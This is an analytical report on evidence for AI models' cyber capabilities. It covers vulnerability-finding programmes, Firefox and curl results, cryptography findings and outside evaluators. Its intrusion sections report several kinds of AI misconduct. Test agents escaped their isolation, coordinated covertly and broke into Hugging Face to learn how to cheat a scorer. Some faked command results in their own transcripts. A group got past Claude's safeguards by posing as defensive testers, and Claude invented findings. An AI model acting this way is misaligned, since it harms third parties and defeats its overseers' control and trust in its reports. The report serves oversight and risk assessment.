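Comparing the two columns would show how much difference a security team makes. Testers could also record how long the team took to notice the model and how far it had got by then. The team should not know when an attack will start and should also see ordinary activity, because people who know a test is under way will treat every odd event as an attack. Repeating the tests with different teams would help separate the model's skill at hiding from one team's skill at finding it.

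Staff would be the main expense. With 12 runs for each of the four tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $8,000 at its median price. Half the runs would need a security team, for up to about 370 hours in total if they lasted as long as the median run in November. At $150 an hour, one analyst would cost about $55,000, and the result would still apply to only one network.

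## Do results on working software confirm the test scores?

AISI spent five months building the single network on which it tested the Astra models, whereas software already in use offers thousands of targets that nobody built as a test. A model that finds a new flaw in a web browser can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it. The program's *maintainers*, who look after its code and decide what to change, judge the finding, and most of them gain nothing by making an AI company look good. A flaw that maintainers have accepted is therefore some of the strongest evidence of cyber capability.

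### From a report to a fix

Most flaws that a model claims to have found have not got that far. Each stage between a first report and a fix removes one reason for doubt and leaves others:

| Stage | What happens | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Someone sends the maintainers a description of the flaw | The flaw may not exist |
| Reproduced | Another person makes the program misbehave in the same way | The misbehaviour may be harmless |
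| Accepted | The maintainers agree that the flaw weakens security | It may matter only in conditions that never occur in practice |
| Rated | Maintainers or outside experts judge how severe it is | Attackers may still be unable to use it |
| Fixed | The maintainers change the code and release an update | Users may not have installed the update |

A headline count of flaws means little unless readers know what stage the flaws have reached, because a company can truthfully announce thousands when nearly all are at the first stage. Even a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, shows only that someone accepted the flaw, and many entries are trivial.

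### Project Glasswing's numbers

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major browser and operating system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed.

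Its scan of open-source software is easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with a count for each stage. On 2 November, it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
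| Patched | 629 |

The first number is 60 times the last. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has looked at it. Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidates. They judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real, but they have reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first, so a smaller share of the rest may be real.

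"Valid" is also a broad category. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 (63%) went straight to maintainers without a firm's review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. In November, Anthropic's count of reported findings fell because many turned out to be duplicates of one another.

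Severity ratings shrink the count further. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, or 90.6%, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. The model had therefore overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. Anthropic used these results to estimate how many serious flaws the model had found in total:

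$$N_{\text{serious}} = N_{\text{rated serious}} \times P(\text{real}) \times P(\text{serious}\mid\text{real})$$

For the 6,202 findings that the model had rated serious, this gives 6,202 × 0.906 × 0.689, or nearly 3,900. The estimate holds only if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

The number of patches is the hardest figure to inflate, and in May it was very low. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports in 281 projects but only 97 patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that maintainers had patched so few, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic's explanation was that most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded.

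More time has resolved only part of this objection. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reports, up from 6%. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some were probably duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes, but the reports are now too old for recency to explain the gap.

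Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy. For each finding it publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Any change to the details would produce a completely different hash, so when Anthropic later reveals the finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not rewritten its claim. But most findings are still secret. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 entries two months after its announcement. By November the dashboard listed about 95 public CVE records. The hashes also cannot show what the models looked for and failed to find.

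### Firefox

Mozilla's scan of its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had early access to the model and worked with Anthropic, so it is not independent. But its engineers had to write and ship a fix for every flaw they counted, and Firefox's code is public.

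Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and much better techniques for using them, so the twelvefold increase does not measure the difference between the two models. After the first scan, Mozilla built a harness that runs many copies of a model at once, each looking for flaws in one file. The model writes and runs test cases to check suspected flaws, which removes many false alarms. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 without this kind of harness, and they produced too many false alarms to be useful.

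Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found about 300 of the flaws fixed in April. Outsiders reported 41, and the rest were found by other models and older methods such as *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large amounts of random or distorted input to make it crash. Earlier searches had missed two of the flaws that Mozilla describes, which were 15 and 20 years old.

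Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, but not that anyone has shown how to use it in an attack. Mozilla bases the rating on signs such as certain memory errors and assumes that an attacker could exploit them with enough effort. It generally doesn't build an exploit to test this assumption.

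Most single flaws would not be enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a *sandbox*, an isolated process with few privileges. Several of the flaws Mythos Preview found would help an attacker escape the sandbox, but only if the attacker already controlled the process inside it. Mozilla let the model change Firefox's code to simulate that control. This gave the model a foothold, much as the router mistake did for models in Zero Energy.

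The Firefox results therefore confirm that Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in large, well-tested software. They are weaker evidence about whether it could attack a Firefox user, which depends on the exploit-building skills that ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure. Mozilla's logs also recorded failed attempts to escape the sandbox. The models repeatedly tried a method that human researchers had used in earlier years, but a change to Firefox's design blocked it each time.

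Mozilla wrote in April that it had found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, and that it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. These judgements by experienced engineers are about the kinds of flaw the model can find, and they don't measure what share of Firefox's remaining flaws it would find.

### curl

The best-known sceptical verdict came from the curl project, whose data transfer program runs in phones, cars and servers and has more than twenty billion installations. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found the word amusing because only the AI had confirmed them. His team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other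 three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to Mythos, because the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. He also said that AI tools were much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

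In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic found a much more serious problem in curl using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws. Stenberg's team confirmed it within hours and brought forward the next release by two weeks. It was the first curl flaw rated high since 2023. The team did not rate it critical because they thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult in practice and an attempt would most likely just crash the program. Stenberg called the report "awesome", partly because it included everything needed to reproduce the problem.

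The scanner's next results were much less impressive. On 5 November it sent curl an automatic email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities, and Stenberg reported what his team made of them:

| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs, or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

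When the scanner claimed something was wrong with the code, it was right 91% of the time, but curl's maintainers judged only 11% of its claimed vulnerabilities to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 94.2% comes from outside firms, whose standard includes flaws that maintainers might decline to fix. Curl also differs from most projects because people and tools have searched it so thoroughly that few vulnerabilities may be left. Results from one project can't show how much each difference explains the gap, but they do show that a real flaw is not always a vulnerability.

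### The burden on maintainers

Someone has to check every report, including the wrong ones. Mozilla had more than 100 people contributing code to the effort, but many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because it gave them time to rest and work on features again. The relief was temporary, though. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg wrote that month that the reports had pushed the main maintainers close to the limit of what they could manage. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that others can help assess them. Attackers can see those reports too,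 which Stenberg regrets but considers unavoidable.

He complains especially about reports in which an AI has combined options that no real user would combine. Such a report can be technically correct without making any user safer. Dismissing it doesn't always help, because the CVE programme's rules allow someone else to assign a number to a flaw that the project has ignored.

The burden on maintainers also makes the number of patches a poor guide to how fast Claude's ability is improving. Between May and November, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while patches grew by about three a day. When reports arrive that much faster than fixes, the number of fixes depends mostly on how much time maintainers have. A better model could find twice as many flaws without leading to any more patches. The patch count is therefore a lower bound on the number of real flaws Claude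 has found.

### Missing failures

All these counts cover only successes. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws in 281. The models may also have found real flaws in the other 700 or so, because nobody had reviewed most of the candidate flaws. Without knowing how much code the models searched, how often they tried and what it cost, nobody can calculate a success rate comparable with those from AISI's tests.

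The counts also don't show how many flaws the models missed. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release soon after the May scan. If nearly all of them were in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, the model had found only about one in 18. That was a single scan by someone outside the project, so repeated scans with a better harness might have found many more.

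Testers could estimate the total with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds *n*₁ flaws, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* of them appear in both, then the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two searches find 20 and 30 flaws, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 60, of which the searches found 40. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. Two similar models would tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

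The unreported failures matter a great deal to the claim that AI can find nearly all the flaws in a program, which defenders would like to believe. They matter much less to the claim that AI can find dangerous flaws, because an attacker may need only one, and that flaw is real even if many searches elsewhere failed.

### Help from people

People contributed both before and after the models searched. Mozilla's staff and automatic signals selected the files for models to examine. Its engineers built the harness and improved it with feedback from the people who fixed the bugs. Outside firms decided which of Anthropic's findings were real. A critic could reasonably credit the results to people and models together, and say they do not show what a model can do by itself.

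A reviewer who confirms a flaw after the model has found it doesn't help find it. Without the reviewers, the model would have produced the same flaws mixed with more mistakes. An attacker could skip most of this checking by trying each suspected flaw to see whether it worked.

Help with choosing targets is harder to dismiss. A person who sends a model to a risky file has already done part of the search, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, detailed hints doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on web applications. But the model still has most of the work to do, because it must notice the flaw and write a test that triggers it. And at curl, the May scan covered all 178,000 lines of the main code. The Firefox results are good evidence that a model can search within a file, but weaker evidence that it could plan a search of the whole browser.

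### Smaller models

Another objection is that Mythos Preview may not be special, because a smaller model might recognise the same flaws if shown the right piece of code. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Showing a model only faulty code makes the task much easier, because it can't raise a false alarm. If a share *p* of a program's functions (its small units of code) contain a flaw, and a model flags a share *d* of the faulty functions and a share *f* of the sound ones, then the share of its warnings that are correct is

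$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

A small model might flag 90% of faulty functions and 5% of sound ones. If it were tested only on the faulty functions in a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them faulty, it would find nine of the ten and look excellent. On the whole program, it would also raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. For 90% of its warnings to be correct, it could flag only about one in 10,000 sound functions.

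However, a harness that tests each suspected flaw can remove many of the false alarms, so a weaker model in a good harness might do well. Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find what it called an impressive number of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

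The evidence for a gap between Mythos Preview and the public models is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, which tests exploitation. A fair test of finding flaws would give several models the same version of a program, with the same harness and budget, and have maintainers judge all the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Firefox and curl instead used different models at different times, after earlier searches had already removed some of the flaws.

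### Security proofs for 123 libraries

*Formal verification* can show that a program has no flaws of a precisely stated kind, which finding flaws can never do. Someone writes a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, and a simple, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms every step. Testing cannot cover every input, because even a 100-byte input has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

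Proofs of this kind used to take years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found.

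The proofs are narrower than the comparison with seL4 might suggest. One is about a library for RISC-V, an open chip design, and shows that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers or reveal secrets.

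A proof checker is a better check on Claude's work than a human reviewer in one respect, because fatigue and trust in the author don't affect its result. If it accepts a proof, the property follows from the stated assumptions. So the results confirm that Claude can produce long, exact arguments about real software without logical errors. People still have to judge whether the property is the one that users need.

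The checker's approval doesn't show how autonomously Claude worked. The checker would accept a proof whether Claude wrote it alone or an engineer had to step in ten times to fix it. Measuring autonomy would require records of who chose the libraries and properties, how often people intervened, and how many libraries Claude attempted without success.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Google DeepMind's AI agents found two weaknesses in a different kind of target: RSA, a widely used mathematical method for encrypting data and creating digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found easier ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit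 keys and to factor the keys themselves. These keys are now found mainly in older systems.

Some results in cryptography are easy to check. If someone claims to have factored a key, anyone can multiply the two factors and see whether they produce the original number. A claim that an attack now needs less computation is harder to check, because cryptographers have to examine the method and the estimate of the computation it needs, or pay to run the attack in full.

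The agents worked with expert cryptographers, so the findings confirm only what such a team can do. They do not show that the agents would have chosen a promising approach, or recognised a dead end, without the experts. This matters because agents failed at this kind of judgement in Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research.

Anthropic's own work on cryptography in July is better evidence of autonomy. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a standard encryption method. Neither result affected systems in use. Willison (2026) reports that the model worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000, and that when people intervened, it was mostly to stop it from giving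 up.

Those interventions still involved some judgement. When the model proposed easier targets, the researchers told it to keep to the original ones and look for something worth publishing. They set the standard that the result had to meet, although they didn't supply the mathematics. Without this guidance, the model might have stopped early with a minor finding, as the agents in the shadow evaluation did.

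We can infer little about larger keys from the RSA findings, because a 2048-bit key takes roughly a billion times as much work to break as a 1024-bit key with the standard factoring method. In early November, Kovacs described the larger keys as still secure. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that by the end of the month, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining rumours that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA, but the article gives no evidence that they were true.

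On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models from each company had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the companies had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. But they now aim to replace the encryption on their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Such an expensive step suggests that they consider the result important, but outside cryptographers will need to see the methods to judge how serious the weaknesses are and how much of the work the models did alone.

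## What do real intrusions by AI agents show about capability?

Intrusions into working companies show how AI agents perform against ordinary defences and staff who do not know an attack is coming, rather than in a test someone designed. But there is no comparison group, and usually nobody counts the failed attempts. The main account also often comes from a company with an interest in how the event looks.

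### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had entered part of the systems that run its service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

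OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the test of exploit-building, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. It had turned off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched found a way to communicate through shared internal software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

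The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no model had ever solved. Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

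As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed with the strings they already had. Instead, they spent days breaking into another company to get round it. The break-in is strong evidence that the agents can hack, but it does little to show that they have good judgement. Results from open-ended research show a similar gap between skill and judgement.

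According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

### What a range could not have shown

In AISI's Zero Energy range, the models effectively started inside the network and nobody responded to them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started outside the company's network. They had help from login credentials that its users had accidentally published, but they had to find these themselves. Nobody had planted a route for them or told them to attack the company.

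The agents also used previously unknown flaws to move through OpenAI's test environment and to get out of it. Willison (2026) notes that the maker of the shared software has since credited eight vulnerabilities to OpenAI in its release notes. This confirms the flaws were real, but not that the agents found all eight.

Cyber ranges usually test one agent at a time, but here hundreds of agents shared discoveries. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Scores for single agents may therefore understate what an attacker with many agents could do.

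The two models' roles fit their test results. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and at Hugging Face it mostly followed the research model. One Sol agent got onto a server by repeating an attack that another agent had developed, but the system blocked its attempts to go further.

The incident also provides a first data point on defenders, whom the ranges left out. Hugging Face's monitoring, which itself uses AI, detected the attack, and the company removed the intruder. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's estimate that the agents had been inside for about two and a half days, or 60 hours. If defenders had a 5% chance of removing an intruder in any hour, the intruder would last that long with a probability of

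$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$$

Hugging Face's chance was therefore probably below 5% an hour. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. It might respond much faster next time.

### How good is the evidence?

The evidence about this intrusion is unusually good for a real attack. Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents before it knew whose they were. OpenAI later found stolen credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, analyses more than 500 files that the agents had left in public places.

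METR read about 1,300 transcripts, and its evidence mostly concerns how the agents behaved. Its investigation did not cover how far the agents got into Hugging Face, so the figure of 41 servers comes from OpenAI.

Some agents had also tampered with the records. METR found fake command results in at least 96 transcripts. All looked like small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler fakes. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and Sol made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

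Nobody can repeat the attack to see whether it would work again, because OpenAI has shut down the research model. OpenAI mentions "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities" but doesn't say how many. It is also unclear what to count, because the 700 agents shared what they learned and so did not make 700 independent attempts, and METR did not examine whether they had attacked other companies.

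The cost of such attacks is also uncertain. OpenAI had let some agents do far more reasoning than its customers can buy. An attack that needs hundreds of these agents may be too expensive for most criminals, even though a single run on Zero Energy cost only $168.

Experts also disagree about how well defended the target was. OpenAI says the agents attacked "hardened production environments". The security company Elastic calls their path familiar and says its existing detection rules watch for such behaviour. Elastic sells those rules, but its objection is reasonable. The agents may have needed new flaws to leave OpenAI's systems but much less ingenuity to move around inside Hugging Face.

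### The espionage campaign of 2025

The evidence from an earlier case is much weaker because only one company can see it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do defensive security testing. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

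If "a handful" means five, the success rate was about 17% (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%). People chose these targets, so the rate does not apply to organisations in general. Few incidents come with even a rough count of targets.

Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, and did not publish a calculation. The share depends on whether one counts time or decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work, which is between 1% and 14% of the total time. People had a much larger share of the decisions, because they picked the targets and approved each major step.

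Even so, the labour saved could be large. If people still do a share *h* of the work, the same team can run up to 1/*h* times as many operations, or 5 to 10 times as many at the shares Anthropic gives. The true gain must have been smaller, because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

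Outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the traces that would help other defenders recognise the same intruder. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called Anthropic's report a marketing stunt. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Researchers quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* said agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human help.

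Beaumont's objection remains the strongest, because Anthropic named no victims and published no traces, so outsiders still cannot check the 80% to 90% figure. The doubts about what agents can do now look weaker, since agents completed a 32-step attack on a cyber range within seven months and broke into Hugging Face within ten. But those later attacks do not prove that the models available in September 2025 could do the same. In AISI's low-budget test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that month, could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. That result fits fairly well with an operation in which people approved every stage, the AI made things up and most targets kept the attackers out.

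### Have attacks risen with the scores?

Two incidents are too few to establish a trend. If better models lead to more dangerous crime, attacks should become more common as test scores rise, especially attacks that use *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's maker). OpenAI's scores on ExploitGym more than tripled in the six months to November 2026.

The evidence on attacks is much less precise. The NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said they exploited familiar weaknesses. In mid-September, the security analyst Sanabria reported seeing no increase in the use of zero-days in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). Both accounts suggest that AI is helping attackers do more of what they already did, but neither gives a figure for the change that could be compared with test scores.

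Anthropic's published figure counts banned accounts rather than intrusions. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The number of bans depends on how many people use Claude and how hard Anthropic looks for misuse, and many of the account holders may never have broken into anything.

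The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggest that more kinds of attacker now let AI run much of an operation. In one case, a Russian espionage group used AI agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work for criminals who stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

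Security companies see the victims of an attack rather than the accounts behind it. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an attack in which an AI agent copied a company's internal database within an hour. Researchers at his company, Sysdig, had never recorded an AI-driven intrusion before, which suggests that such cases were still rare or hard to recognise.

The number of AI-led intrusions on record depends on several things besides the models' ability:

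$$R = N \times s \times d \times a$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that succeed, *d* is the share of successes that victims discover, and *a* is the share of discovered intrusions that investigators recognise as the work of an AI agent. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed, victims discover half of the successes, and investigators recognise AI in a fifth of those discovered. The record would contain 10 intrusions. If publicity about Hugging Face made investigators three times as likely to recognise AI, it would contain 30, even though attackers had not changed what they did. This could explain some of the rise since September.

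### Why zero-day attacks have not followed

There are several possible reasons why attacks using new flaws have not visibly increased along with the scores.

Attackers may not need zero-days. Sanabria argues that criminals avoid extra work and still make plenty of money from flaws that are several years old. The NCSC's finding about familiar weaknesses supports this, as does the 2025 campaign, which relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools. If Sanabria is right, AI should first increase the number of ordinary attacks, and zero-days should become common only when the old methods stop making money.

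Safeguards may also be keeping the best models away from attackers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. But only trusted partners could use the Mythos models, and Fable had been available for less than three months, so there was little opportunity for misuse. Safeguards can hinder defenders too. Leading commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack, so it had to use the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

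Poor detection is a third possibility, and OpenAI's experience makes it credible. Its monitoring raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared software. They took the software offline and blocked the routes they knew of, then resumed cyber tests two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. If OpenAI can miss an attack by its own agents, other organisations may well miss attacks from outside. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests.

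Finally, the ability may not carry over from tests to real companies. Sanabria points out that benchmarks usually have no active defenders and that real networks are too complex for a benchmark to reproduce. Agents did get into a real company, Hugging Face, so the ability can carry over. But they might succeed only occasionally, or only with hundreds of agents and no limit on cost.

The first two explanations currently have the most support, and both can be true. Ordinary criminals have little reason to look for new flaws, and most of those who want to find them don't have access to the strongest models. Poor detection could be hiding part of a rise, but nobody knows how much.

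### What only a rate can show

One confirmed intrusion shows that AI agents can break into a real company. It is very weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because the break-in would look the same however many other attacks had failed. If the agents had seriously attacked only Hugging Face, their one success would fit any success rate above 2.5%. If they had also failed against 99 similar companies, the results would fit a rate between 0.03% and 5.4%.

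Knowing whether the danger is growing requires records that investigators keep in the same way every year. The total number of attacks is a poor measure, because it changes with the effort that goes into finding them. The share that use zero-days is better. If *U* intrusions use unknown flaws, *K* use known ones and investigators detect the same fraction *d* of each, then the recorded share is

$$\frac{dU}{dU+dK}=\frac{U}{U+K}$$

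Better detection would not change the share of recorded attacks that use unknown flaws. These attacks are probably harder to detect, so the recorded share would be too low, but it would still show a trend if the difference in detection stayed about the same.

Such records could also help distinguish between the explanations. If open-weight models fall no further behind, attackers should be able to download one as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about April 2027. If safeguards are the main barrier to zero-day attacks, the share of attacks that use zero-days should start to rise soon afterwards. If attackers don't need new flaws, that share should stay low until companies get better at fixing known ones.

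## How independent are the outside checks, and how much can they see?

METR could read the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI let it. Most outside checks on leading AI systems also depend on the developer's permission. The developer decides who can test a model before release and which internal records testers can read, and it often has a say in what they publish.

### Terms of access

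Testers may have only *black-box* access to a model, which lets them send requests and read the replies, or *white-box* access, which also lets them examine its internal workings. An evaluator with extensive access to a model can still have little access to the company's internal data, and vice versa. Independence depends partly on who pays for the work and who can change the text before publication. If other people can repeat the work, they don't have to trust whoever did it first.

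These terms differ between evaluators, and METR's differ between its own projects:

| Check | Access to the model | Internal data | Payment | Who may edit or redact | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, test of Mythos 5.2 before release | API | Answers to a questionnaire and an interview | Unpaid | Anthropic could edit, METR signed off | Partly, if they have access to the model |
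| METR, October assessment of Anthropic | Did not use unreleased models | Extensive | Unpaid, with free tokens | Anthropic could redact | No |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Early access, safeguards off | Not needed | UK government | Developer's rights unclear | No, the range is private |
| CAISI, Kimi K3 (with AISI) | US models had safeguards off | Not needed | US government | Developers' rights unclear | Partly, since ExploitBench uses public flaws |
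| Epoch AI, tests on its own work | Public models | Not needed | OpenAI has paid Epoch for other work | Epoch grades and publishes | Not exactly, since Epoch grades by hand |

AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, are publicly funded, so they don't depend on the companies they test. But governments have their own interests. For example, CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 compared a Chinese model with American competitors.

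Epoch AI needs the least permission, because it mostly tests models that anyone can pay to use. But it has had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024.

The evaluators also have ties to one another. METR lists AISI as a funder and a partner, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on AI models. METR and AISI have mostly studied different things, so their link does little to weaken their findings so far. It would matter more if one were checking the other's work.

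### Two checks of the same model

METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 twice, under very different terms. In the test before release, METR had API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR could presumably have withheld approval, but readers see only the final version, so they can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a technical detail or softened a judgement.

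METR handled an earlier disagreement more openly. When it found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, it published both its original review and an updated one covering Anthropic's planned changes. Each has an appendix describing how the two differ, so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

Tests before release also rely heavily on what the company tells the testers. For Mythos 5.1, METR used its own tests only to supplement earlier trends and information from Anthropic. If Anthropic had left out an unflattering result, METR might not have noticed.

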